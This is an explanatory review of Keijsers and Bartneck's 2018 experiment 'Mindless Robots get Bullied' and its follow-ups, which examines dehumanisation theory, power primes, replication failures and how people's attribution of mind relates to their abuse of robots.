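# Keijsers and Bartneck's 2018 study of robot bullying, "Mindless Robots get Bullied"

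## Why people might bully robots, and what dehumanisation theory predicts

In *Mindless Robots get Bullied* (2018), Merel Keijsers and Christoph Bartneck of the University of Canterbury in New Zealand studied why people verbally abuse robots. They asked whether dehumanisation, or coming to see others as less than fully human, makes it easier to be cruel to robots, as psychologists think it does with people. Participants who saw less mind in a virtual robot (one that existed only on a screen) gave it more aggressive responses, but a technique expected to make them see less mind in it did not.

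Keijsers earned degrees in social psychology and in statistics from Utrecht University, then a doctorate in social robotics at Canterbury, according to John Cabot University's page *Keijsers, Merel*. Bartneck had been publishing experiments on robot abuse since 2005.

### Bullying or vandalism?

People had attacked robots in public often enough for researchers to take notice. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015) describes children who persistently blocked a robot's way, said bad things to it and sometimes kicked or punched it. *The morality of abusing a robot* (Bartneck and Keijsers, 2020) describes the destruction of hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot, in Philadelphia, and a drunk man's assault on a K5 security robot in a Californian car park. Such attacks are rare per encounter, and one delivery-robot company told Semafor in April 2026 that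 it had trouble of this sort in less than 1% of 100,000 trips.

The word "bullying" goes back to Salvini, Ciaravella and colleagues (2010), in *How safe are service robots in urban environments?*, who watched people meet robots at a public demonstration in South Korea. Young people were extremely curious about the robots and quite often aggressive towards them. Keijsers and Bartneck take from this work an argument based on the form of the aggression. Somebody who wants to wreck a machine can set fire to it, scratch it with a key or crash its interface, but people mostly kicked the robots, insulted them and tried to force their movements, which is how people torment a living creature. They seemed to want to interact with the robots, even if in a nasty way.

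That position is tidier than Salvini's own. Salvini and colleagues define bullying as any improper and violent behaviour that aims to damage a robot or impede its work, which includes plain vandalism. In an interview for VICE's *When Humans Bully Robots, There Will Be Consequences*, Salvini compared robots with phone boxes, which vandals also attack, and was mainly worried that a sabotaged moving robot might hurt someone. Some attacks don't fit the idea of bullying well. *Robot Vandalism* (2026) examines the burning of Waymo's driverless cars in Los Angeles in 2025, an attack on a K5 in San Francisco and the destruction of hitchBOT, and argues that political or ideological motives can explain some attacks of this kind. A psychological theory of robot bullying therefore only has to explain the cases where the attacker treats the robot as a person.

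### Shocks and hammers

In earlier experiments, reported in *Robot Abuse*, Bartneck, Rosalia and colleagues (2005) wanted to find the limits of the Media Equation, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass's thesis that people treat computers and other media as social actors. If the thesis held completely for robots, people should be exactly as cruel to robots as they are to each other.

Bartneck's team restaged Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment with a robot as the learner. Milgram had ordered participants to give a learner stronger and stronger electric shocks; the learner was an actor and received none. The robot had an expressive face and arms that shook harder as the voltage rose, and it used a synthetic voice to beg participants to stop. Participants had to add 15 volts after every shock, and the experimenter urged anyone who hesitated to continue, up to three times. All 20 participants went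 to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40% in the version of Milgram's study that the team copied.

Bartneck and Hu (2008), in *Exploring the abuse of robots*, reported the same experiment again and admitted that, because every participant reached the top of the scale, nobody could tell how much further they would have gone. The human comparison figures also came from Milgram's own work, done decades earlier in another country.

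Bartneck and Hu therefore gave participants a harsher task, which was to destroy a robot. Each participant first spent three minutes guiding a small, cheap robot with a torch. Some had a "smart" robot that followed the light well, and others had a "stupid" one that veered to the side because one of its light sensors was turned down. A computer then reported that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence, and the experimenter gave the participant a hammer and told them to kill the robot before it could pass on its genes. Participants hit the stupid robot about three times as many times as the smart one.

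The experiment is too weak to show that people are rougher with robots that seem to have less mind. Only 25 students took part, the number of blows bore no clear relation to the number of pieces, and a camera fault lost the sound from two thirds of the sessions, which the researchers needed to measure hesitation. Bartneck and Hu also recognised that a clever robot might look more expensive, and that one hard blow might be meant as a mercy killing. The participants were following orders, and Bartneck and Keijsers later conceded that the hammer study may have measured obedience. It was still unclear what people would do to a robot if nobody told them to hurt it.

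### Mind attribution, anthropomorphism, dehumanisation

Mind attribution is the extent to which a person judges that something can think and feel. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, for instance by asking how capable a robot is of various emotions and kinds of thought. The score reflects the person's judgment, so it can be high even for a machine that has no mind.

Anthropomorphism is a broader term for ascribing human qualities to something that is not human, such as a god, a dog or a car. In 2007, the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that three things drive it. First, when a machine has a humanlike feature, such as a voice, people apply what they know about humans to it. Second, people find an erratic machine easier to predict if they attribute intentions to it. Third, people who lack company look for it in things. Roboticists also use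 the word to describe a robot's design, so a robot "high in anthropomorphism" looks or behaves more like a human.

The standard account of dehumanisation is Nick Haslam's, which Over (2019) summarises and then criticises in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*. Haslam's team asked people to rate how far various attributes apply to humans and not to other species, and how far they are characteristic of humans. The two ratings produced different lists. Civility, refinement, moral sensibility, rationality and maturity set humans apart from animals, and denying a group these attributes is "animalistic" dehumanisation. Emotional responsiveness, warmth, openness, agency and emotional depth belong to human nature, and denying these is "mechanistic" dehumanisation, which makes people seem like automata. Robots are an odd case for this account, because a mechanistically dehumanised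 person is supposed to resemble one.

Other psychologists define dehumanisation in terms of mind alone. Lasana Harris and Susan Fiske describe it as a failure to consider another person's mental states. A 2025 paper on bullying among children, *Experimental Evidence of Peer Gender Nonconformity Triggering Dehumanization in Children*, likewise treats perceiving fewer intentions, thoughts and emotions in a person as a subtle form of dehumanisation. This definition is the relevant one for the 2018 study. It is also the easiest to apply to robots, because researchers can use a questionnaire to ask the same questions about a machine as about a person.

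### The case for mindless victims

The argument is that most people like to think of themselves as decent, which is hard to do while knowingly hurting a being that can suffer. An aggressor can resolve this conflict by holding back or by seeing the victim as slightly less able to think and feel. Seeing the victim this way lowers its moral standing and weakens the duty to treat it well, so the aggressor can go ahead with a clear conscience.

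Applying dehumanisation theory to robots requires assuming that people feel some of the same reluctance to abuse a machine. There is evidence that they do, since people talk to robots as if the robots understood and try to keep them from harm. If the assumption holds, the theory predicts that the less mind a person sees in a robot, the more that person will abuse it.

Such a correlation would not show which comes first, so Keijsers and Bartneck also wanted to reduce mind attribution and see whether abuse increased. They chose to manipulate participants' sense of power, because an imbalance of power is part of the usual definition of bullying and psychologists had reported that powerful people pay less attention to what others think and feel. In an experiment that Adam Galinsky and colleagues published in 2006, some participants recalled a time when they had power over somebody, and others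 recalled a time when somebody had power over them. All of them then drew a capital E on their own foreheads. Those who had recalled having power were more likely to draw it so that it read correctly from their own point of view but backwards to anyone facing them.

A recollection task like this one, which makes people feel powerful before the researcher measures something else, is called a power prime. Ignoring how an E looks from the front is not the same as thinking that the other person has less of a mind. In 2013, Jason Gwinn, Charles Judd and Bernadette Park ran experiments that directly tested how differences in power affect dehumanisation.

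Bartneck and Keijsers call robots in many ways an ideal target for abuse, since they are plainly subordinate, nobody expects them to hit back and they feel no pain. But their inability to feel pain is also a problem for dehumanisation theory, because a person who is quite sure that a robot feels nothing has no reluctance to overcome, and so no need to dehumanise it.

### The case for victims with minds

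Keijsers and Bartneck later pointed out a deeper difficulty themselves. Bullying aims to intimidate or humiliate, and only something that can feel humiliated can be humiliated. Seeing a mind in a robot ought to protect it, but it also makes the robot worth bullying. On this reasoning, people who see no mind in a robot should leave it alone, or at most damage it as they would a phone box.

Research on people gives this rival prediction some support. In 1999 Jon Sutton, Peter Smith and John Swettenham disputed the common view that bullies are socially inept, and linked bullying to skill at working out what others think. In 2017 Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham drew a more general distinction between violence for gain and violence that the perpetrator thinks the victim deserves. They found that dehumanisation was associated with violence for gain. Their participants, Over reports,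 were more willing to endorse sweatshop labour the more they denied that the labourers could make plans or feel love and pain. Dehumanisation was not associated with violence as punishment, where the perpetrator wants the victim to understand and to suffer.

The evidence from humans that best fits dehumanisation theory comes from harm done for gain, such as running a sweatshop. Robot bullying does not much resemble this, because nobody gains anything by insulting a robot on a screen. It looks more like punishment or teasing.

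Both predictions could be true. Perhaps people only bother to bully a robot if it seems to have some mind, but become more reluctant the more mind it seems to have beyond that. Abuse would then peak at a middle level of perceived mind. If all the participants in a study perceived more mind in the robot than that level, less perceived mind would go with more abuse, and the relationship would be reversed if they all perceived less.

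### Objections to the theory itself

Harriet Over doubts that dehumanisation explains much cruelty even between people. Nazi propaganda called Jews rats and parasites, but it also called them criminals and traitors, which only humans can be. In Over's view, perpetrators see their victims as having minds that are spiteful, jealous and cunning. Being non-human also doesn't reliably lead to mistreatment, since people treat some animals with great care.

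Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, reply that Over attacks a straw man. In their view, dehumanisation means seeing people as lacking humanness to some degree, so a victim can be seen as having some human qualities and still be dehumanised. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, agree that Over attacks an exaggerated version of the theory, but think the critique raises questions the field needed to ask.

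The reply about degrees is fair and defends the modest claim that Keijsers and Bartneck borrowed, but it does less to address a problem of measurement. Earlier work had found that people who attribute fewer human traits to criminals want harsher punishments for them. Six preregistered studies from 2024, reported in *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions*, reproduced that pattern but found that it depended on how flattering the traits were. People may punish those they think badly of, whether or not they think them less human. *A Process Account of Dehumanization*, a defence of the field from 2026, grants that trait lists can mislead, since people would attribute fewer of the listed traits to children than to adults for reasons unrelated to dehumanisation. It proposes studying how people reason about other minds instead.

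The order of dehumanisation and violence is also in dispute. *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?*, a 2025 paper, describes the sociologist Aliza Luft's view that dehumanisation sometimes follows violence, because it helps perpetrators justify what they have done and ease their guilt. The same could happen on a small scale with robots, since someone who has just been rude to one has a motive to decide that it felt nothing.

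### Can anyone dehumanise a robot?

The concept of dehumanisation is also harder to apply to robots, because a person who gives a robot a low mind score may be correct, whereas a person who denies that a prisoner feels pain is wrong. The concept can still apply if people tend to humanise robots to begin with, because a person who comes to see a robot as a mere thing has then stopped attributing human qualities to it. Dehumanising a robot would be the reverse of anthropomorphising it, and a more humanlike robot should be safer from abuse.

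In *Dimensions of Anthropomorphism* (2014), Złotowski, Strasser and Bartneck explored whether anthropomorphism is dehumanisation in reverse. Researchers had treated anthropomorphism as a single scale, but if the idea was right, Haslam's two senses of humanness should appear as two separate dimensions. Złotowski and Bartneck published a test with Japanese colleagues in 2017. They compared the robot Robovie R2 with Geminoid HI-2, an android that looks far more human, and varied how intentional each robot's behaviour seemed. They found no statistically significant differences in the mind or the human traits that participants attributed along the two dimensions. They found a difference only when they separated good traits from bad, with participants attributing more of the bad ones to the Geminoid.

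Keijsers and Bartneck concluded that anthropomorphism is not the reverse of dehumanisation. One null result with two robots is weak support for such a general claim, since a small study can easily miss a real difference. But if they are right, people do not necessarily see more mind in a robot that looks more human. Researchers who study robot abuse would then have to vary the robot's design and measure mind attribution separately, as Keijsers and Bartneck did.

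## The 2018 experiment

Keijsers and Bartneck presented their study at the 2018 ACM/IEEE International Conference on Human-Robot Interaction, which accepted 49 of 206 submissions. The abstract and reference list of *Mindless Robots get Bullied*, and Keijsers and Bartneck's later descriptions of the work, outline the experiment and give the direction of its results, but do not give the number of participants or the size of the effects.

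### How the experiment worked

The experiment took place online. The participants probably came from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do short tasks for small payments, since Keijsers and Bartneck cite two papers on the quality of MTurk data.

Each participant interacted with a virtual robot. It was almost certainly a Nao, a small humanoid, because the paper cites Choregraphe, the software for simulating one. The reference list also includes a video editor and a synthetic voice called "Princess". In a follow-up experiment, *Teaching Robots a Lesson*, Keijsers, Kazmi and colleagues (2019) used the same tools to record an animated Nao, edit the recording and give the robot a different voice. If the 2018 experiment used the same method, participants were replying to prerecorded clips.

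Keijsers and Bartneck tried to lower mind attribution by giving some participants a power prime. The others received no prime. They cite two of Galinsky's studies as precedents. One used the recollection task. In the other, an earlier study, some participants were told they would be the manager in a coming task and others the builder, who follows instructions.

The robot was either more or less humanlike, and the prime was either present or absent, which made four conditions.

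Keijsers and Bartneck measured abuse by how aggressively participants responded to the robot. Keijsers and colleagues later described this measure as the number of rude comments people made to the robot. Such a count does not distinguish mild put-downs from vicious insults.

The paper cites a mind attribution scale that Megan Kozak, Abigail Marsh and Daniel Wegner published in 2006. In the follow-up, the scale had ten items, and participants completed it after the task, rating statements such as that the robot "was capable of engaging in thought" or of experiencing emotion. Participants in 2018 probably also completed it after the task, because such statements only make sense to someone who has already met the robot.

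### What Keijsers and Bartneck found

Participants who received the power prime attributed about as much mind to the robot as participants who did not, even though psychologists had reported that people with power attribute less mind to other people.

Participants still differed in how much mind they attributed to the robot, and those who attributed less gave more aggressive responses. The paper takes its title from this correlation. A more humanlike appearance or manner did not by itself predict more or less aggression.

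Keijsers and Bartneck distinguish a main study from the rest of their work, and in the main study the results depended on the combination of robot and prime:

| Robot | Prime | Amount of abuse | Did mind attribution predict abuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More humanlike | None | No significant drop | Yes |
| More humanlike | Power | No significant drop | Yes |
| Less humanlike | None | No significant drop | No |
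| Less humanlike | Power | Significantly less | Yes |

Statisticians call this moderation, meaning that the link between two things (here mind attribution and abuse) changes with a third. How much mind a participant saw in the robot helped to predict how rude that participant would be in three of the conditions, but not when the robot was less humanlike and there was no prime.

That exception is a problem for the theory because it occurred in the condition most like ordinary life. Delivery and security robots on the street mostly look like machines, and passers-by have not just done a task to make them feel powerful. But one condition contains only a fraction of the participants, so a real link could easily have gone undetected. Keijsers and Bartneck also cite a textbook on choosing between rival statistical models, which suggests that they compared several. If they did, the pattern needs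 to be confirmed in a second sample before anyone relies heavily on it.

The drop in abuse was also surprising, because if power encourages bullying, the participants who received the prime should have been more abusive. In 2019, Keijsers and colleagues summarised the result by saying that power had decreased derogatory behaviour towards the robot. This is broader than the original abstract, in which the decrease applies only to the less humanlike robot.

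### Is it dehumanisation?

Keijsers and Bartneck concluded that people dehumanise robots and that this is linked to aggression, as it is between people. They thought it differs from the dehumanisation of people, because a sense of power did not cause it. They also thought it differs from anthropomorphism, because making the robot more or less humanlike did not predict how people treated it.

The data do not establish the first part of this conclusion. Dehumanisation is supposed to be a process in which someone comes to see less mind in a victim, but a single questionnaire only measures how much mind a person sees at one moment. A participant with a low score may have denied the robot a mind in order to insult it, or may have believed all along that robots are machines. Showing a process would take at least two measurements, or a treatment that changed the score.

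The result on anthropomorphism concerns the robot's design, not how human the robot seemed to participants. In *Pay Them No Mind*, Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel (2021) call mind perception a fundamental part of anthropomorphism. In that sense, anthropomorphism did predict abuse in 2018, since mind attribution did. The finding about design is narrower, because two versions of a small robot on a screen may not have differed enough to affect abuse. A comparison between a Nao and a box on wheels might have had a different result.

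### Why the power prime may have failed

Keijsers and Bartneck's explanation is that power leads people to dehumanise other people but not robots. This assumes that the prime made participants feel powerful, which a manipulation check can test, for instance by asking them how powerful they feel. Keijsers and colleagues included such a check in the follow-up, giving the 2018 failure as their reason. Participants in the powerful role reported feeling more powerful but still saw no less mind in the robot, which supports the original explanation.

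Priming may also do little to increase people's sense of power over a robot if they already take their superiority for granted. In the follow-up, the less powerful participants had to act as assistants and accept answers they might disagree with. They still rated their power at 0.77 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.87 for the participants in charge.

Another possibility is that power primes do not work very well on anybody. In 2019 Keijsers and colleagues still called power a "well-established prime" for dehumanising behaviour between people, but attempts to replicate related work on perspective-taking had already produced poor results. The replication atlas kept by FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, has an entry titled *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* for Galinsky's 2006 paper, which contains the experiment with the letter E. The entry lists one replication,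 from a large 2016 project called Many Labs 3, and records it as a failure.

There was at least one other attempt. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the experiment in person and ran adapted versions online with American and British participants. Only the online Americans leaned in the predicted direction. Across all the samples, the odds ratio was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.33), where 1 would mean that power had no effect. That is compatible with no effect or with a moderate effect in either direction.

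The evidence for other outcomes is not much stronger. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports three preregistered studies of whether feeling powerful makes people care less about their reputation. The researchers tried both common techniques, asking participants to recall a time they had power and exposing them to words associated with power. Only a carefully modified recall task worked as a prime, and overall the studies found no evidence that power affected concern for reputation.

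MTurk may be a particularly bad place to use a recall task. Rinderknecht (2019) reports in *Effects of Participant Displeasure on the Social-Psychological Study of Power* that MTurk workers widely dislike these tasks. If Keijsers and Bartneck used one, they may have irritated some participants without making them feel powerful. But irritation should have made participants ruder, and the only significant change in abuse was a decrease.

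The psychologists who developed these methods have defended them. Lammers and colleagues (2017), who include Galinsky, found that the effect of recalling power depends on how easily the memory comes to mind, and suggested that replications could fail where people struggle to think of an example. *Social and Personal Power* is a reply by researchers whose own study, which also used a recall task, was replicated in 2019. It argues that the replication's results largely support the original ones, that the effect on stereotyping was weaker because the measure was unreliable, and that there was no effect on people's readiness to act because the instructions had been altered.

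These explanations may be correct. If so, a prime works only with the right memories and instructions, and its failure in a new setting is very weak evidence about that setting. None of these replications repeated the experiments by Gwinn, Judd and Park on power and dehumanisation, which are the closest precedent for the 2018 study, so power may still make people dehumanise each other. But that effect is in doubt, so it is too early to say that robots are an exception to it.

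### Did participants feel threatened?

Participants abused the less humanlike robot less after the power prime, so the prime seems to have had an effect. Keijsers and colleagues suggested that the robot had made participants feel threatened. Earlier research had found that meeting a robot can make people worry about practical matters, such as losing their jobs, and, more abstractly, about what makes humans special if a robot can do everything they can. Threat can make people aggressive, and feeling powerful can make them less sensitive to threats from other groups. The power prime might therefore have reduced abuse by calming people down.

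This would explain why power had the opposite effect to the one expected of bullies. It explains less well why the effect appeared with only one of the robots. The more humanlike robot should be the greater threat to human uniqueness, so the calming effect of power should have been at least as visible with it. Perhaps the prime was only strong enough to offset a mild threat, or perhaps the drop was a chance result in one of four conditions. Keijsers and Bartneck proposed the idea as something to test, and made threat one of the factors in their follow-up.

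### Cause and correlation

The prime was the part of the experiment that might have shown that seeing less mind in a robot causes people to abuse it. The experimenters decided who received it, so the primed and unprimed groups should have been alike in every other respect. If the primed group had then seen less mind in the robot and been ruder, that would have supported a causal link, although power might also have made people ruder in some other way. But the prime did not change mind attribution, which varied only because participants differed, and any other difference between them could explain the rudeness. Keijsers and colleagues make the same point about their follow-up, where they again measured mind attribution but did not manage to change it.

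Abusing a robot might lead people to attribute less mind to it. Participants probably filled in the questionnaire after the exchange, so those who had been rude could have given the robot lower scores to excuse themselves. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) found that participants thought a robot more capable of feeling pain when somebody harmed it than when nobody did. Harm also affected how much mind they saw in the robot overall, raising it indirectly and lowering it directly. However, these participants were judging harm done by somebody else and had nothing to excuse, so reverse causation remains possible for the 2018 result.

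Some people may be unpleasant to everyone. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (2018) reports the association named in its title, and Keijsers and colleagues mention narcissism among the traits associated with a tendency to dehumanise. A narcissistic participant might both insult the robot and rate it as mindless without either causing the other. The same could be true of a bored participant who typed something rude for fun and then gave the robot the lowest marks on every question. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to measure personality and attention too, or find a way to change mind attribution directly.

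The correlation is some evidence for dehumanisation theory, whose prediction could have failed but held in most of the conditions. If people mainly abused robots because they saw minds worth humiliating, those who saw more mind should have been ruder, but in this experiment they were politer. However, other theories also predict such a correlation.

### Rude replies and bullying

Keijsers and colleagues raised the online setting as a weakness of the 2018 study. People are more likely to bully each other online than face to face, supposedly because they are anonymous and invisible and no bystander can step in. Keijsers and Bartneck had assumed that the setting would increase the amount of abuse without changing its causes. Bullies and victims do describe online and offline bullying in much the same terms, which supports this assumption, but that evidence is about people bullying other people,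 not robots.

Another open question, according to Bartneck and Keijsers, is how far a robot on a screen can stand in for one in the room. People do react to virtual characters. When Mel Slater and colleagues restaged Milgram's experiment in 2006 with a virtual victim, participants' heart rates rose as they gave stronger shocks. A review by Jamy Li concluded that physically present robots provoke stronger responses than virtual ones. But Sam Thellman and colleagues found that a robot's influence depended on whether people experienced it as a social actor, and that having a body did not affect whether they did.

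They also explain why researchers accept such compromises. Ethics boards may object to an experiment in which people have to attack something, and a good robot is expensive to replace. Participants who know a scientist is watching want to make a good impression, so they are unlikely to bully anything. Researchers therefore use a proxy, such as abusive language or cutting a robot's power supply.

Bartneck and Keijsers point out that people may leave out pleasantries because politeness makes no difference to a robot. An experiment that uses rude language as a proxy for bullying might then be measuring participants' wish to appear rational. In the 2018 experiment, a participant who thought the robot had no mind would have had no reason to be polite to it, and would have scored low on mind attribution and perhaps high on rudeness without being cruel. Whether this explains the result depends on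 what the rude comments were. Since nobody needs to insult a machine in order to be rational, the explanation would fit curt comments but not elaborate insults.

An insult is not always bullying. According to Keijsers and colleagues, abuse involves an imbalance of power, an intention to hurt or humiliate, and too little provocation to justify the aggression. For this reason, they did not treat the punishments in their own follow-up as abuse. If a bully needs a target that seems able to feel humiliated, the participants who saw the least mind in the robot were the least capable of bullying it, even though they responded most aggressively.

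Onlookers seem to share some of this doubt. *Can Robots Be Bullied?* (2021) compared people who watched videos of a robot being mistreated with people who watched similar mistreatment of a human. Most viewers in both groups called the mistreatment wrong or immoral, but those who watched the robot associated it less strongly with bullying and were less willing to intervene.

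## Later experiments on mind attribution and the mistreatment of robots

Keijsers and Bartneck followed up the 2018 study twice, both times with Friederike Eyssel of Bielefeld University in Germany. In *Teaching Robots a Lesson* they manipulated power again, in a task where participants punished a robot for its mistakes. In *Pay Them No Mind* they instead told people whether a robot could think and feel.

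### Cutting a robot's energy

In *Teaching Robots a Lesson*, Keijsers and colleagues had participants help a Nao robot learn to recognise emotions. In each round, the participant looked at a picture of a face, the robot guessed the emotion, and the participant set the robot's energy supply from 0 to 100 as feedback. With less energy, the robot's lights dimmed and its speech became slow and slurred. The researchers had decided beforehand which faces the robot would get wrong. They measured punishment as the average energy a participant allowed the robot after a wrong answer, so a lower number means harsher punishment.

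Online, 143 people did this with a virtual Nao, and another 74 did it in a laboratory with a physical one. Some were teachers, who decided for themselves what each face expressed. The rest were assistants, who had to follow the answer in their instructions and saw a reminder of their subordinate role whenever they gave feedback. Both groups could choose how severely to punish the robot.

Before the task, participants watched a two-minute video about robots. Some saw an extra 20 seconds, in which the narrator mentioned fears that robots would replace workers and warnings about AI from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Keijsers and colleagues meant this to make people feel threatened, but those who saw it did not rate robots as more threatening in a questionnaire after the task. The researchers therefore called it a "threat reminder" and warned against assuming that feelings of threat explained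 its effects. They suspected that the video was too abstract, since earlier experiments had shown participants robots that outperformed people or refused orders, and people don't expect a Nao to take over the workforce. Participants also answered the threat questionnaire last, so any alarm may have worn off during the thirteen rounds with an apologetic robot.

### When seeing more mind went with harsher punishment

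The researchers scored mind attribution on a scale whose lowest and highest ratings were 1 point apart, and estimated how energy changed with it. Among assistants who had not seen the reminder, the slope was 39.82, so the model predicts that a participant who gave the robot the highest possible rating would allow it about 40 points more energy than one who gave it the lowest. Few participants' ratings were anywhere near that far apart. The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average, was about 0.2, which corresponds to 0.2 × 39.82, or about 8 points of energy.

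The slope was different for everyone else. Seeing the reminder changed it by −67.44, and being a teacher changed it by −52.86. For teachers who had seen the reminder, both changes apply, along with a further correction of +80.64. The sums are as follows:

| Role | Threat reminder | Slope | Energy change for 0.2 more mind attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | No | 39.82 | 8.0 points more |
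| Assistant | Yes | −27.62 | 5.5 points less |
| Teacher | No | −13.04 | 2.6 points less |
| Teacher | Yes | 0.16 | Almost none |

Only the assistants without the reminder punished the robot more mildly the more mind they saw in it, as dehumanisation theory predicts. Assistants with the reminder punished it more harshly the more mind they saw in it. Keijsers and colleagues find this intuitive, because a cleverer robot is better able to overthrow people. But they note that threat seems to work differently between humans, as people who feel more threatened by others tend to attribute less mind to them.

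Keijsers and colleagues' claim to have replicated the relevance of mind attribution to aggression is true only in a loose sense. In the 2018 study, lower mind attribution was associated with more abuse in both groups that received the power prime. In the follow-up, power largely removed this association, and a short addition to a video reversed it.

The statistics are also fragile. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. It was 0.05 for the slope of 39.82 and 0.051 for the change that came with being a teacher. The evidence that the reminder changed the slope was stronger, with a p-value of 0.01. But the researchers fitted a larger model first and dropped whatever was not significant, which tends to make the remaining effects look more certain than they are.

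The experiment also tested the idea that power had reduced abuse in the 2018 study by making people feel less threatened. The online results fit this idea quite well. Teachers who saw the reminder allowed the robot 47 points of energy on average, while assistants who saw it allowed only 38. Without the reminder, teachers were slightly harsher than assistants. In the laboratory, however, teachers who saw the reminder were the harsher group, allowing 50 points compared with the assistants' 59. A manipulation check also failed, so the idea remains speculative.

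Participants treated the embodied robot more mildly on average, though the gap nearly closed among teachers who had seen the reminder. Keijsers and colleagues include embodiment among the factors they assume caused differences in punishment, which goes too far because they did not assign people at random to the two robots. The online participants were MTurk workers, nearly all living in the United States, with an average age of 40. The laboratory participants were recruited in New Zealand through campus posters, student Facebook pages and word of mouth, and those who gave their age averaged about 28. Age made no difference to punishment online, but the researchers could not check this in the laboratory group. Any of these differences between the groups might explain the milder treatment.

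Keijsers and colleagues acknowledge that punishment in this task is not abuse. Participants were responding to mistakes, as instructed. A conscientious teacher might cut the robot's energy because they think it can learn from the punishment. In that case, attributing more mind to the robot would lead to harsher punishment without any hostility.

### Telling people that a robot has a mind

Manipulating power had now failed twice to change mind attribution. In *Pay Them No Mind*, Keijsers and colleagues tried a more direct method, writing two descriptions of the same robot. One introduced a robot with "his very own personality", which became upset when people mistreated it and had been excited and a little nervous about its first experiment. The other described a machine that could mimic being upset but had not felt excited or nervous.

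The method worked in a pilot study, in which 51 people read extended versions of these descriptions and rated the robot's capacity for various emotions and thoughts from 1 (very incapable) to 5 (very capable). The average was 2.64 for the robot with a mind and 1.90 for the one without. The difference is large for this kind of research, although even the first group rated the robot as more incapable than capable on average.

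In the first experiment, 193 MTurk workers read one of the two descriptions and then a scene in which somebody mistreated the robot. The person insulted it, played with its energy supply, refused its offer to split some money evenly, or switched it off after it had asked to stay on. The robot responded emotionally, responded without emotion, or did not respond. Combining the descriptions with the responses gave six conditions.

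Participants who had read that the robot had a mind condemned the mistreatment a little more, at 3.27 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.96 for the others. The robot's response also seemed to matter, but no two kinds of response differed significantly after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The difference between an emotional response (3.29) and none (2.86) came closest to significance. Keijsers and colleagues thought that any protest might have made the mistreatment seem worse, perhaps just by reminding readers that the person was misbehaving.

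The descriptions differed in more than whether the robot had a mind. The robot with a mind was also described as having a personality and being proud of its appearances in demonstrations, so some readers may have defended it because they found it likeable.

The second experiment gave its 67 participants a chance to do something unkind. Each participant first read one of the descriptions, adapted to Vector, a toy robot about 9 cm long that chirps, drives around and shows expressions with its eyes. They then played with Vector for ten minutes, following a list of things to try, which included stroking its back, asking it for a fist bump, telling it that it was a bad robot and shaking it upside down.

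Afterwards, participants chose one of four reviews for the researchers to display beside Vector at the laboratory's open day. All four were positive, but two were condescending, and one of these called Vector "just a silly little robot". The researchers treated choosing a condescending review as an attempt to humiliate the robot.

Participants who had read that Vector had a mind again condemned mistreatment more (3.98 versus 3.57 on a five-point scale). But the description had no significant effect on whether they chose a condescending review (p = 0.26). Keijsers and colleagues concluded that making a robot appear to have a mind does not seem to discourage bullying.

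If seeing less mind in a robot caused the abuse in the 2018 study, people who read that Vector had no mind should have been more willing to humiliate it. The experiment does not support this causal explanation, and it shows that people's opinions about abuse can change without a detectable change in their behavior. Perceiving a mind in Vector might also have had two opposite effects that cancelled out, giving people a reason to spare it while making it seem possible to humiliate.

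### A test that could easily miss an effect

Each group had only 33 or 34 people. Suppose half of those who read that Vector had no mind chose a condescending review. The experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the share in the other group was below 20%. A share of 30% would still have been a substantial protective effect, but the experiment would probably not have detected it.

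The researchers also did not measure mind attribution in the second experiment. They relied instead on the pilot study, whose participants had only read about Vector and seen a picture. Participants in the experiment spent ten minutes with the lively robot, which may have influenced them more than the paragraph they had read and left the two groups with similar views of its mind by the time they chose a review.

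The measure of humiliation is even more doubtful. Participants who condemned mistreatment more strongly were more likely to choose a condescending review, and the odds roughly tripled for each extra point on the condemnation scale. Keijsers and colleagues suggest that people might want to protect a robot from harm without thinking it deserves respect, as they do with pets. A simpler explanation is that some of the condescending reviews were affectionate. One included the words "I love it!" and described Vector as adorable. When the researchers had other people rate this review, it averaged 3.15 on a scale from 1 (very condescending) to 5 (not condescending at all). Participants who chose it may well have been fond of Vector, and the researchers acknowledge that they do not know whether anyone intended to humiliate the robot.

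Other researchers have changed a robot's behaviour or backstory and tested how willing people were to harm it. Keijsers and colleagues review several of these experiments, and the results conflict. Kate Darling and colleagues found that people hesitated longer before harming a simple bug-like robot if they had heard about its personality. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz had a Nao robot build a tower, then told participants to order it to knock the tower down. People were less likely to insist if the robot protested emotionally than if it stayed silent. In an earlier experiment by Bartneck's team, participants took longer to switch off a robot that had been both intelligent and agreeable. But Aike Horstmann and colleagues found that when a robot objected to being switched off, people hesitated longer if it had shown no social behaviour beforehand.

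People may have been surprised when a robot that had been purely functional objected, and surprise would slow them down whether or not they thought the robot had a mind. These experiments also mostly measure reluctance to follow an instruction. Someone who hesitates when a researcher asks them to hit a robot might never have thought of hitting it on their own.

### Retaliating against a rude robot

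Yam, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *When your boss is a robot*, studied what people do to a robot that, unlike Vector, has criticised them. Like many psychologists, they distinguished agency, the capacity to plan and act, from experience, the capacity to feel. They predicted that people would attribute more agency to a humanlike robot, therefore take its criticism as deliberate abuse, and retaliate.

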